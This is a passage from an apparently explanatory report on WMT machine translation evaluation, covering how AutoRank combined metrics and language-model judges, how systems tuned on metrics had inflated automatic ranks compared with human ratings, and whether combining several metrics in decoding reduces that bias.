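| Tower-70B | 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.732 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 91.6 |
| CUNI-GA | 3.7 | 3.39 | 0.726 | 1.22 | 2.3 | 82.1 |
| IKUN | 3.7 | 3.39 | 0.638 | 4.49 | 3.9 | 81.7 |
| CycleL | 22.5 | 27.00 | 0.031 | 27.00 | 27.0 | not rated |

CUNI-GA's MetricX score converts to $1 + 26 \times (3.7 - 1.8)/(22.5 - 1.8) = 3.39$ and its CometKiwi score to $1 + 26 \times (0.732 - 0.726)/(0.732 - 0.031) = 1.22$, for an average of 2.3. The whole difference between CUNI-GA and IKUN comes from CometKiwi.

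*Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the human scores. Among the 15 English–Czech systems that people rated, CUNI-GA ranked second on CometKiwi, fourth by AutoRank, joint tenth on MetricX and twelfth in the human ranking. The four systems closest to it by AutoRank, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CUNI-MH, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4, had human scores between 87.7 and 91.2, at least 5 points above CUNI-GA's. The raters scored CUNI-GA only 0.4 points above IKUN, although the difference was significant.

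CUNI-GA's CometKiwi score also looks unusual compared with those of systems with similar MetricX scores. Six other English–Czech systems scored between 3.3 and 3.9 on MetricX, and all had CometKiwi scores between 0.638 and 0.664. If CUNI-GA had scored about 0.65 on CometKiwi, its AutoRank would have been close to 3.7.

The obvious explanation is that the team searched for translations with a high CometKiwi score. The system's name suggests the 2023 genetic algorithm, whose weighted sum of metrics could include a QE version of COMET. But that description covers only the earlier work, and we can't tell from the scores which metrics the 2024 system used. If it used CometKiwi-XL, there was direct interference with half of AutoRank. If it used only an older relative of CometKiwi, the gap comes from errors that the two metrics share. Inflation is likely in either case, but the CometKiwi score doesn't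 prove it.

CUNI-GA's high AutoRank probably didn't keep any other system from getting human ratings. The last closed system to qualify was CommandR-plus, in ninth place, and the next closed system, TranssionMT, was eleventh. If CUNI-GA's AutoRank had been 3.7, TranssionMT would have moved up to tenth, which was still too low to qualify.

The size of the AutoRank gap between CUNI-GA and IKUN means little by itself, because it depends on how badly the weakest systems scored. CycleL and three others scored so badly that most of the remaining systems fell between 1 and 5. Without those four, CUNI-GA would have had an AutoRank of about 5.8 and IKUN about 10.7. Despite its name, AutoRank is not a system's position in the list, and CUNI-Transformer was twentieth with an AutoRank of 4.7.

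### Tower-70B: first on every automatic ranking

Tower-70B, from the translation company Unbabel, had an AutoRank of 1.0 in all 11 language pairs. Pombal and colleagues, who are also from Unbabel, state that it chose its outputs by MBR decoding with COMET, so in this case we don't need to infer the interference from the scores.

The table shows the human results, starting with the language pairs in which Tower ranked highest. English–German and Japanese–Chinese use MQM penalties, where lower is better, and the others use ESA scores.

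| Language pair | Tower-70B | Highest-ranked other system | Tower's place among the systems | Official rank range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 91.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 91.2 | 1st of 15 | 2–2 |
| English–Ukrainian | 89.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 90.5 | 2nd of 10 | 1–2 |
| English–Hindi | 90.5 | TranssionMT, 91.3 | 2nd of 10 | 1–4 |
| English–Chinese | 89.6 | GPT-4, 89.6 | 2nd of 12 | 2–4 |
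| Czech–Ukrainian | 92.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.0 | 3rd of 11 | 3–4 |
| English–Russian | 88.1 | Dubformer, 89.1 | 3rd of 13 | 3–5 |
| English–Icelandic | 80.2 | Dubformer, 84.3 | 3rd of 10 | 4–4 |
| English–German (MQM) | 1.9 | GPT-4, 1.6 | joint 3rd of 17 | 2–9 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 1.9 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.4 | 4th of 14 | 4–8 |
| English–Spanish | 88.9 | Dubformer, 93.4 | 5th of 13 | 5–9 |
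| English–Japanese | 89.7 | ONLINE-B, 91.1 | 6th of 12 | 7–7 |

The official rank range counts human translations as entries. Its first number is one more than the number of entries that significantly beat the system, and its second is the total number of entries minus the number that the system significantly beat. Tower's range of 2–2 in English–Czech means that only the human translation significantly beat it and that it significantly beat all 14 other systems, so people agreed with AutoRank that Tower came first among the systems. In English–Ukrainian and English–Hindi, another system had a higher score, but no entry significantly beat Tower.

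Kocmi and colleagues count eight wins for Tower, in every pair except English–Spanish, English–Icelandic and English–Chinese. Their count is generous because they sort entries into groups and call every system in the top group a winner, ignoring the human translation. In English–Japanese, Tower is in the top group although six of the 12 other entries significantly beat it.

Tower was a strong system, placing third on average in the human rankings and never lower than sixth. AutoRank's main error was to overstate its lead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a useful comparison because no metric chose its outputs. The organisers produced its translations themselves, with three example translations in the prompt and the randomness turned off. AutoRank put Tower ahead of Claude in all 11 language pairs. Human raters scored Tower higher in five and Claude higher in six, though the two were only 0.1 points apart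 in English–Spanish and English–Russian.

### Did MBR decoding cause Tower's lead?

The organisers say the mismatch is likely due to metric bias from MBR decoding. In their summary of the findings, they say that the automatic ranking used COMET, the same metric as Tower, which isn't quite accurate. AutoRank used CometKiwi-XL and MetricX, so if Tower's scores were inflated, it was through errors that these metrics share with COMET.

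CometKiwi is more closely related to COMET than MetricX is, and Tower's lead was often larger on CometKiwi. In Czech–Ukrainian, Tower scored 0.9 on MetricX and Claude 1.0 (lower is better), while on CometKiwi Tower scored 0.719 and Claude 0.683. On the AutoRank scale, Tower led by about 0.1 on MetricX and 1.3 on CometKiwi. The human raters put Claude slightly ahead. Tower's lead over the next system was also larger on CometKiwi in German, Spanish, Icelandic and Russian, but about equal on the two metrics in Hindi and Japanese. This is consistent with CometKiwi sharing more of COMET's errors than MetricX does, but the best systems may also simply score closer together on MetricX.

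MBR decoding probably doesn't explain all of Tower-70B's CometKiwi lead. When Pombal and colleagues switched a smaller Tower model from greedy decoding to MBR decoding with COMET, its English–Chinese CometKiwi score rose by 0.72 points out of 100, or about 0.007 on the scale used here. Tower-70B's lead in Czech–Ukrainian was 0.036, five times as much. The comparison is rough because the model, the test set and the version of CometKiwi were all different. Still, it suggests that much of the lead had other causes, such as better translations or the metrics Tower's developers used to filter its training data.

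Some of Tower's fall in the human ranking could also have happened without metric tuning. A system that is first on every automatic ranking can't move up when people rate it, so ordinary errors in the metrics can only show up as a fall. AutoRank also misplaced systems that, as far as anyone knows, were not tuned on a metric. In English–Chinese, the raters put GPT-4 first, but AutoRank placed it sixth among the systems they rated.

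### When people disagree with both metrics

In English–Czech, AutoRank's error for Llama3-70B, an open language model from Meta, was about as large as its error for CUNI-GA, even though no metric was used to choose Llama's translations. The organisers had produced them in the same way as Claude's. Llama's AutoRank was 4.1, slightly better than CUNI-DocTransformer's 4.4, but the human raters gave Llama 77.4 and CUNI-DocTransformer 84.3.

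The separate metric scores help to distinguish the two cases. Llama scored 4.0 on MetricX and 0.640 on CometKiwi, which is not an unusual combination. The online service ONLINE-B scored almost the same, with 3.9 and 0.640. Both metrics seem to have overrated Llama, perhaps because they share a weakness unrelated to tuning. CometKiwi rated CUNI-GA far higher than MetricX did, and the human ratings were much closer to MetricX's.

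Comparing metrics reveals inflated scores only if tuning affects the metrics unequally. Tower ranked first on both MetricX and CometKiwi in every language pair, so its ranks alone could not show whether its scores were inflated. A system tuned on both metrics could look just as consistent. In English–Japanese, three systems had the same AutoRank of 1.9, but human raters ranked CommandR-plus second of 12 and NTTSU and Team-J ninth and tenth. CommandR-plus and NTTSU also had nearly identical scores on MetricX (2.7 and 2.6) and CometKiwi (0.730 and 0.731), so these scores don't explain why raters ranked them so differently.

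In such cases the best evidence is an account of how the developers trained the system and chose its outputs. WMT required each participating team to submit an abstract about its system before it could enter the human evaluation. But the organisers collect the online services' translations without the companies' involvement and publish the results anonymously. ONLINE-B had the highest human score in English–Japanese, and outsiders can't tell whether its developers tuned it on a metric.

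## What did the organisers change for 2025 and 2026, and did it work?

For 2025 the organisers added language models as judges to AutoRank and changed its formula. The judges made the automatic ranking much better, but Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system trained on metrics, still came first in 15 of 16 language pairs. Human raters gave it the best score of any system in only one pair. For 2026 the organisers plan to have people rate almost every system and to publish no automatic ranking beforehand.

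### How the 2025 AutoRank works

The 2024 AutoRank averaged two learned metrics. The 2025 version, which Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe, averages five scores with equal weight:

- GEMBA-ESA with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, without a reference
- GEMBA-ESA with Command A, a language model from the company Cohere, also without a reference
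- MetricX-24-Hybrid-XL, with a reference
- XCOMET-XL, with a reference
- CometKiwi-XL, without a reference

The organisers added the judges mainly to reduce the advantage of systems that use a metric to choose their outputs. The GEMBA-ESA prompt also names the target language, so a judge may detect a fluent translation into the wrong language, an error that CometKiwi can miss.

The five scores use different scales. For each metric $m$, the formula takes a system's score $x_s$, subtracts the median score $\tilde{x}$ and divides by the distance between the best score, $Q_{100}$, and the 25th percentile, $Q_{25}$:

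$$z_s^{(m)} = \frac{x_s^{(m)} - \tilde{x}^{(m)}}{Q_{100}^{(m)} - Q_{25}^{(m)}}$$

It then averages the five results into $\bar{z}_s$ and stretches the averages so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets $N$, the number of systems:

$$\text{AutoRank}_s = 1 + (N-1)\,\frac{\bar{z}_{\text{best}} - \bar{z}_s}{\bar{z}_{\text{best}} - \bar{z}_{\text{worst}}}$$

The next table shows this calculation for four of the 42 English–Czech systems, using the published metric scores. Laniqo is a 9-billion-parameter system whose developers used both MBR decoding and quality estimation.

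| Scaled score | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Laniqo | TranssionMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 judge | 0.60 | 0.69 | −0.24 | −1.29 |
| Command A judge | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.27 | −1.54 |
| MetricX | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.39 | −2.55 |
| XCOMET | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.57 | −1.72 |
| CometKiwi | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.41 | −2.48 |
| Average | 0.656 | 0.511 | 0.174 | −1.915 |
| Published AutoRank | 1.0 | 3.4 | 8.6 | 42.0 |

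Laniqo's XCOMET score, for example, is 0.608. The median is 0.505, the best score is 0.639 and the 25th percentile is 0.459, so the scaled score is $0.103 / 0.180 = 0.57$. Laniqo's average scaled score of 0.174 gives an AutoRank of $1 + 41 \times (0.656 - 0.174)/(0.656 + 1.915) = 8.7$. The published value is 8.6, and the difference comes from rounding in the metric scores.

The organisers changed the scaling because a few terrible systems could squeeze the good ones together at the top of the 2024 scale. The new formula only partly fixes this. Dividing by $Q_{100} - Q_{25}$ stops the worst systems from determining how much weight each metric gets. But the last step again fixes the worst system at $N$, so the squeezing returns. For example, half of the 42 English–Czech systems have an AutoRank of 11.2 or better. Subtracting the median has no effect on the result, because it shifts every system's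 average by the same amount.

The 2024 formula, applied to the same five sets of scores, would have given 1.4 to Shy-hunyuan-MT, 3.5 to Gemini and 9.5 to Laniqo. The new scaling therefore made little difference here, and most of the improvement had to come from the new metrics.

The organisers made two exceptions to the five-score average. For language pairs with no human reference, such as English–Italian, they left out CometKiwi, which was redundant because MetricX and XCOMET can both run without a reference. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, they used only chrF++, because nobody had shown that the other metrics work for these languages, and the metrics also agreed with one another less there than in almost any other language. Marathi had the same problem, but chrF++ wasn't an option because there were no references.

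### Did the language-model judges help?

The judges helped a lot in English–Czech. Laniqo had the second-highest XCOMET score of all 42 systems, but the GPT-4.1 judge ranked it 30th, with a score of 69.9 out of 100 compared with Gemini's 91.5. Laniqo would have come fourth and Gemini seventh on the three trained metrics alone, scaled in the same way. Adding the judges moved Laniqo down to around 14th and Gemini up to second. Human raters agreed with the judges, ranking Gemini first and Laniqo 17th of the 19 systems they rated.

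The next table extends this comparison to eight language pairs, all with English as the source language. It gives the rank correlation between each automatic score and the human scores, calculated from the organisers' published results. A negative value means that the automatic score tended to reverse the human ranking.

| Target language | GPT-4.1 judge | Command A judge | MetricX | XCOMET | CometKiwi | AutoRank |
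|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Russian | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.69 |
| Japanese | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.63 |
| Korean | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| Estonian | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Icelandic | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Italian | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.38 | not used | 0.83 |
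| Egyptian Arabic | 0.74 | 0.39 | −0.43 | −0.56 | −0.83 | −0.27 |

The GPT-4.1 judge on its own matched the human order at least as well as AutoRank in all eight pairs. Averaging it with the trained metrics usually made the ranking worse.

These correlations probably make the trained metrics look worse than they are. They cover only the 18 or 19 systems per pair that people rated, most of which qualified through a good AutoRank. A system that has a high average despite doing badly with the judges must have done well on the trained metrics, so selecting systems by their average lowers the trained metrics' correlations. The trained metrics can do well when the differences between systems are large, as they did for Icelandic, where the rated systems ranged from good to nearly useless.

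Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, also looked at how the metrics disagreed on individual paragraphs. For each paragraph, they sorted the systems into ten equal groups by each metric. In 56% of cases, a translation's highest and lowest groups were at least four apart. In the most common large disagreement, XCOMET placed a translation highest and the Command A judge placed it lowest, as in Laniqo's Czech scores.

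### Did the judges favour their own translations?

GPT-4.1 and Command A were also contestants, and Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, a version of Command A tuned for translation. The judges could therefore have favoured their own outputs, as *Navigating the Metrics Maze* had warned.

The scores show little sign of this. The GPT-4.1 judge put Gemini first in all eight pairs. Among the rated systems, it gave GPT-4.1's own translations an average rank of 2.3, compared with 3.5 from people, but the Command A judge ranked them almost as high, at 2.4. In the four of these pairs where people rated plain Command A, the Command A judge ranked it lower than people did, 9th on average compared with 8th.

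The one suspicious case is CommandA-WMT in Icelandic. The Command A judge ranked it sixth, the GPT-4.1 judge 13th and the human raters 14th. But the Command A judge also ranked UvA-MT, a University of Amsterdam system built on a different model, fifth in Icelandic, while the human raters ranked it 13th. Cohere doesn't list Icelandic among Command A's supported languages, so the judge may just be poor at evaluating Icelandic.

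A metric used for judging can also become a tuning target. Kocmi and colleagues warned in August 2025 that some teams had used GEMBA-ESA as a reward in training. For those teams it was no longer a held-out metric, even if they ran its prompt on a different language model.

### Shy-hunyuan-MT: first on AutoRank, usually third to fifth with people

Tencent trained Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system, first on translations from several stronger language models and then with reinforcement learning. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the reward combined XCOMET-XXL with GEMBA scores from the language model DeepSeek V3. AutoRank used the smaller XCOMET-XL and GEMBA scores from two other models, so three of its five parts were closely related to the metrics in the reward.

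The next table compares the AutoRank and human rankings of Shy-hunyuan-MT, Gemini and Laniqo. The ranks include only systems that people rated, and exclude human translations. Tied systems share the better rank.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Laniqo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Korean | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 16 → 18 |
| English–Chinese | 1 → 2 | 2 → 9 | 15 → 18 |
| English–Czech | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 13 → 17 |
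| English–Russian | 1 → 2 | 3 → 1 | 13 → 18 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 1 → 3 | 2 → 1 | 15 → 15 |
| English–Serbian | 1 → 3 | 2 → 1 | not rated |
| English–Icelandic | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 | not rated |
| English–Italian | 1 → 4 | 3 → 1 | 10 → 18 |
| English–Ukrainian | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 14 → 18 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 1 → 4 | 3 → 1 | 16 → 18 |
| Czech–German | 1 → 5 | 4 → 1 | 13 → 20 |
| English–Estonian | 1 → 5 | 2 → 1 | 8 → 13 |
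| English–Maasai | 1 → 5 | 8 → 1 | not rated |
| English–Japanese | 1 → 7 | 3 → 1 | 18 → 18 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 → 12 | 8 → 3 | not rated |
| English–Bhojpuri | 17 → 18 | 1 → 1 | not rated |

In the 15 language pairs where AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, its average human rank was 4.2, about three places lower. That is a slightly bigger drop than Tower-70B's in 2024, though people rated more systems per pair this time. Some of the differences between systems were small. In Italian, for example, Shy-hunyuan-MT did not differ significantly from the three systems ranked above it.

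It was still the best constrained system overall (in 2025, this category meant open models of at most 20 billion parameters), and only one or two systems of any size beat it in Chinese, Czech, Russian and Serbian. A translation researcher who re-rated 40 Serbian documents scored it 85.8, close to Gemini (87.4) and the human translation (86.9) and above GPT-4.1 (82.8).

Kocmi and colleagues say that Shy-hunyuan-MT's reward may explain why its AutoRank was too high. The separate metric scores support this for XCOMET. The system had the highest XCOMET score in seven of the eight pairs in the correlation table, and in Czech its scaled lead over Gemini was larger on XCOMET than on any other metric.

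The evidence that GEMBA favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT is weaker. In the seven language pairs other than Egyptian Arabic, the system's average rank was 3.1 from the GPT-4.1 judge and 3.6 from people. Its GEMBA scores may be a little inflated, most clearly in Japanese, where the judge ranked it third and people ranked it seventh. But most of the gap between AutoRank and the human ranking came from the trained metrics, including MetricX, which was not part of the reward as far as the findings show. Either MetricX shares errors with XCOMET, or it overrates this kind of translation for some other reason.

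### What the other teams optimised

Metrics influenced many entries. Eleven teams reported using MBR decoding, and nine reported using quality estimation. The organisers also gave participants CometKiwi scores for most of the recommended training data to make filtering easier. AutoRank included a larger version of CometKiwi, so any team that filtered with those scores had indirectly tuned its system on a metric closely related to one used to judge it.

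The next table shows what some teams reported and how far their systems moved, on average, between AutoRank and the human ranking. It covers the 13 language pairs that AutoRank ranked with learned metrics and judges, leaving out Egyptian Arabic. Not every system took part in all 13.

| System | Reported use of metrics | Average change in place |
|---|---|---|
| Laniqo | MBR decoding and quality estimation | down 3.5 |
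| Shy-hunyuan-MT | reward from XCOMET-XXL and GEMBA | down 2.5 |
| CommandA-WMT | MBR decoding with MetricX-XL over 20 candidates | down 2.4 |
| UvA-MT | CometKiwi-XXL chose its training translations | down 2.3 |
| GemTrans | reward from several translation metrics | down 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | none known | up 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none known | up 0.8 |
| Algharb | reinforcement learning, MBR decoding with a trained reranker | up 2.2 |
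| Claude 4 | none known | up 4.1 |

The systems that fell furthest had all used metrics, as we would expect from metric bias. In UvA-MT's case, the influence was indirect, through the training data. Its developers had GPT-4o-mini translate the test set's source texts several times, kept the versions that CometKiwi-XXL scored highest, and trained their own model on them. They then used plain beam search, so no metric chose the final output. UvA-MT still had the highest CometKiwi score of any system in Russian, but people ranked it tenth.

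Algharb shows why systems can't simply be penalised for reporting metric use. It used metric-based decoding too, yet it rose in the human ranking and beat every other system in English–Chinese by a significant margin. Its summary in the findings omits which metric it used. If its reranker's errors had little in common with AutoRank's, AutoRank would have been less likely to overrate it, but that is a guess.

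GemTrans, from Google Translate, dropped from joint sixth to 14th in Czech but rose from fifth to joint first in Italian. Its developers found that they could make translations more literal or more creative by changing the mix of metrics in the reward. They submitted the creative version as their main entry because they expected people to prefer its style, though they accepted that it might be less accurate.

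Claude's large rise also shows that metric tuning explains only part of the mismatch. The trained metrics ranked Claude far lower than people did in several languages. Even if no team had tuned on a metric, AutoRank would have put Claude too low.

### Why Egyptian Arabic went wrong

AutoRank's worst failure was in English–Egyptian Arabic. Human raters scored the four systems it ranked highest, Shy-hunyuan-MT, Wenyiil, Algharb and GemTrans, between 1.4 and 3.7 out of 100. They gave 77.0 to GPT-4.1 and 74.0 to Command A, which AutoRank had placed 10th and 15th among the rated systems.

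According to Kocmi and colleagues, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, when the task asked for the Egyptian dialect. Under the ESA instructions, raters should give 0 to a translation in the wrong language. Raters gave Gemini's literary, social media and speech translations between 80.8 and 88.4 but its news translations only 0.9, presumably because it had switched to Modern Standard Arabic for news.

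CometKiwi's input does not specify that the output should be Egyptian Arabic, and its ranking was close to the reverse of the human one. The GPT-4.1 judge did better, correctly placing Gemini (84.5) above Shy-hunyuan-MT (75.0), but the gap was only 9.5 points, compared with 57 in the human scores. The Command A judge gave its highest score to Algharb, which people scored 3.2. Naming the target language in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the judges treat the wrong dialect as a serious error.

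Metric bias alone doesn't explain this failure, because people rated two general-purpose models, CommandR7B and AyaExpanse-8B, as badly as the tuned systems. Tuning may still have made things worse, though nobody has tested this. If learned metrics score formal Arabic above Egyptian, then using them to choose outputs or train a model pushes it towards formal Arabic.

AutoRank used chrF++ to rank the systems in two languages, Bhojpuri and Maasai. In Bhojpuri, chrF++ had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. It also placed Shy-hunyuan-MT, which people scored 1.7, near the bottom of the rated systems. In Maasai the correlation was only 0.24, but even the best translation system scored 9.8 out of 100, so the order of the systems means little.

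### Who received human ratings in 2025

People rated systems in 16 language pairs, using MQM for English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese and ESA for the other 14. Each ESA segment received two ratings, and each MQM segment received one. For ESA, the organisers used only half of the test set. They picked the source texts whose translations differed most between systems, because similar translations provide little evidence of which system is better.

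The human scores are more reliable in some languages than in others. ESA annotators rated a shared set of translations, and the correlation between their scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for English–Japanese, 0.23 for English–Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. Gemini's fall to ninth place in Chinese, its only bad result, is therefore less certain than the Egyptian Arabic scores.

With 60 systems in the contest, the organisers could not afford to have people rate them all. They chose about 18 per language pair in two steps:

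1. They took the eight constrained systems with the best AutoRank.
2. They added the best remaining systems of either kind until they had 18.

The first step protected small open systems, which large commercial models might otherwise have displaced. AutoRank remained the official result for systems that didn't qualify, as in 2024. In English–Czech, more than half of the systems didn't qualify.

A biased automatic score can therefore still decide which systems people evaluate. In Egyptian Arabic, CommandR7B was the last constrained system to qualify, with an AutoRank of 11.3 in the preliminary ranking, and Gemma-3-12B just missed out with 11.7. Human raters gave CommandR7B a score of 3.7. They didn't rate Gemma-3-12B, but they did rate IRB-MT, a system in which the same Gemma model revises its own translations. IRB-MT scored 51.9, the sixth-best result of any system, so Gemma-3-12B would probably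 have scored far above several systems that qualified ahead of it. It missed out because AutoRank overrated systems that wrote the wrong kind of Arabic.

The rule worked better for systems at the top. In the language pairs that people rated, no system that had climbed AutoRank by tuning on metrics kept an unearned first place. But the 2025 contest had 15 extra language pairs with no human evaluation, where AutoRank was the only ranking.

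### The rules for 2026

WMT (2026) plans to rely much less on AutoRank. People will rate every team's main submission, and instead of using automatic scores to drop weak systems, the organisers will spread the ratings over all the systems with what they call dynamic sampling. They may still leave out obviously broken systems, and if there are extremely many entries, they may drop the worst unconstrained ones. As of May 2026, the organisers have not stated in the rules how they would identify those.

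The organisers will also not release a preliminary automatic ranking. In 2025 they published one in August, months before the human results, with a warning that it might favour metric-tuned systems. Without that ranking, teams can't advertise a first place that they later lose in the human evaluation.

Other planned changes affect the ratings and references:

- **Contrastive human evaluation.** The organisers plan to compare systems' translations with one another, using a method derived from ESA, but had not settled the details by May.
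- **Fewer references.** Many language pairs will have no human reference at all, so anyone who scores those systems automatically will need reference-free metrics or judges.
- **Edited machine translations as references.** WMT now encourages translators to start from a machine translation. In 2025 it forbade this because it would bias the evaluation. A reference-based metric could favour systems whose wording resembles the translation that the human started from.
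- **A questionnaire on each system.** Teams must describe how they built their system before WMT will accept it, which could make metric tuning easier to spot if the questions ask about it.

WMT suggests that teams start from the best open systems of 2025, which could spread metric tuning further. It also offers a tutorial for the top one, Hunyuan, which was trained with metric-based rewards. A team that fine-tunes Hunyuan would inherit the effects of that training even if it never ran a metric itself. Rating every system would correct the fine-tuned system's place in the WMT ranking, but metric tuning would still influence its automatic scores elsewhere.

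Under the new rules, a biased score can no longer keep an ordinary system from human raters, which was the problem exposed by the Gemma case. It is harder to predict whether the organisers can rate that many systems reliably, because the same budget will have to cover more of them. As of early October 2026, the conference has not yet taken place, so it is too early to tell how well the rules worked.

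## Does choosing outputs by several metrics at once reduce the bias?

Kovacs and colleagues (2024) found that choosing outputs by a single metric did not generally improve on greedy decoding, which received a penalty of 1.52 from human raters. The best combination of several metrics lowered the penalty to 1.27, but combining two closely related metrics didn't help. Combining metrics also makes a system harder to evaluate, because it leaves fewer metrics that weren't used to choose the outputs.

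### How to combine metrics

Kovacs and colleagues combine the metrics by converting their scores to ranks. Each metric ranks all 128 candidates, and the system outputs the one with the best average rank. Simply averaging the raw scores wouldn't work, because the metrics use different scales and lower scores are better for MetricX but worse for COMET.

They also tried three other rules, which choose the candidate with the best median rank, the best 75th-percentile rank, or a worst rank that is better than any other candidate's worst rank. The next table shows the results of all four rules on invented scores for four candidates, with each metric's rank in brackets. Suppose candidate A contains a false statement that MetricX and XCOMET don't penalise, like the claim about stock in the shipping example.

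| Candidate | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET | CometKiwi | Average rank | Median rank | 75th-percentile rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.70 (4) | 2.00 | **1** | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 0.5 (2) | 0.98 (2) | 0.86 (1) | **1.67** | 2 | **2.0** | **2** |
| C | 0.8 (3) | 0.94 (4) | 0.83 (2) | 3.00 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| D | 1.1 (4) | 0.96 (3) | 0.79 (3) | 3.33 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

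Selecting by MetricX or XCOMET alone would pick A. B has the better average rank because CometKiwi ranks A last. The median rule still selects A, since one low rank out of three doesn't change the median. If a metric with the same weakness as MetricX and XCOMET replaced CometKiwi and also ranked A first, every rule would select A.

Ranks don't reflect how far apart the scores are. XCOMET scores A only 0.01 above B, but this counts as a full place. Among 128 similar candidates, a tiny score difference could move a candidate by dozens of places.

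The two-step version uses QE metrics to shortlist candidates, then selects from the shortlist by MBR decoding with the reference-based metrics. In the example, keeping CometKiwi's top two would leave B and C, so A would be removed before it could be selected using MetricX or XCOMET.

The shortlist saves even more computation when several metrics score the shortlisted candidates. For German, one of the average-rank systems used MetricX-QE and four reference-based metrics, which requires 65,664 metric runs per segment. The two-step system with the same five metrics and a shortlist of 32 requires 4,224.

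### What the human raters found

Kovacs and colleagues tried many combinations and used automatic scores on separate development data to select the ones for human rating. Raters scored four of them in all six language pairs:

- **Average rank, with lexical metrics.** This used metrics whose licences permit commercial use, including MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET, BLEURT, YiSi and four lexical metrics.
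- **Average rank, without lexical metrics.** This used MetricX, MetricX-QE, COMET, BLEURT and YiSi.
- **Two-step, several metrics.** MetricX-QE made a shortlist of 32, and MetricX, COMET, BLEURT and YiSi chose from it.
- **Two-step, MetricX only.** MetricX-QE made the same kind of shortlist, and MetricX alone chose from it.

For the African and Indian languages, every system except the MetricX-only one also used the COMET variants built for those languages. The table shows MQM penalties (lower is better). An asterisk marks a significant difference from greedy decoding (p < 0.05).

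| Language pair | Greedy decoding | Average rank, with lexical | Average rank, without lexical | Two-step, several metrics | Two-step, MetricX only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six pairs | 1.52 | 1.27* | 1.28* | 1.27* | 1.53 |
| Chinese–English | 2.56 | 2.49 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 2.81 |
| English–German | 2.22 | 1.89 | 1.83 | 1.69* | 2.13 |
| English–Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.31* | 1.28* | 1.39* | 1.84 |
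| English–Swahili | 1.03 | 0.75* | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.70* | 0.86 |

The three broader combinations beat greedy decoding in all 18 comparisons, six of them significantly, whereas the single metrics lost 18 of their 24. The overall penalty fell by about 16% (p < 0.001 for each combination), but the improvement in Chinese–English was too small to be meaningful.

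Kovacs and colleagues write that the average rank with lexical metrics did best in every language pair except Hindi, but in their table it did best only in Swahili and Hausa. The three broader combinations were about equally good, so on these results the two-step version is the obvious choice because it needs less computation.

Raters didn't score the other three ranking rules. With the same metrics, choosing by the worst rank gave nearly the same automatic scores as choosing by the average. For example, the scores on XCOMET, which these combinations didn't use, were 85.1 and 85.2 respectively.

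The type of error also changed. Choosing outputs by a single metric had mostly made the translations less accurate, but choosing them by the broader combinations made them more accurate than greedy decoding.

| Penalty, all six pairs (lower is better) | Greedy decoding | Average rank, with lexical | Two-step, several metrics | Two-step, MetricX only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
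| Fluency | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Style, terminology, conventions | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The MetricX-only system improved style and fluency but lost accuracy, with an accuracy penalty of 0.98. In Chinese–English, even the broader combinations of metrics were slightly less accurate than greedy decoding, with penalties of 1.79 to 1.96 compared with 1.72.

The sentence about the undispatched order shows both the benefit of combining metrics and the noise in the ratings. The average rank with lexical metrics chose "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon", which avoids the invented claim about stock and got 2 points for fluency. The same rater gave 5 points for accuracy to the MetricX-only system's choice, which said that the order "is not yet ready", but 0 to CometKiwi's choice, which said that it "was not ready yet". Because each translation has only one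 rating, only the averages are worth interpreting.

### Do the metrics need to have different errors?

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that each metric overrates different bad translations, so a combination is less likely to choose any of them. The two two-step systems provide a fairly clean test in German and Chinese, where they had the same candidates and the same MetricX-QE filter. They differed only in whether the final choice used MetricX alone or together with COMET, BLEURT and YiSi. Adding the three metrics lowered the penalty from 2.13 to 1.69 in German and from 2.81 to 2.55 in Chinese.

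Part of this gain could come from COMET being a better metric than MetricX for choosing outputs. But COMET alone had penalties of 2.07 and 2.65, so the combination also did better than COMET. The rest of the gain might come from BLEURT or YiSi, but raters never scored outputs chosen with either metric alone, so this is untested.

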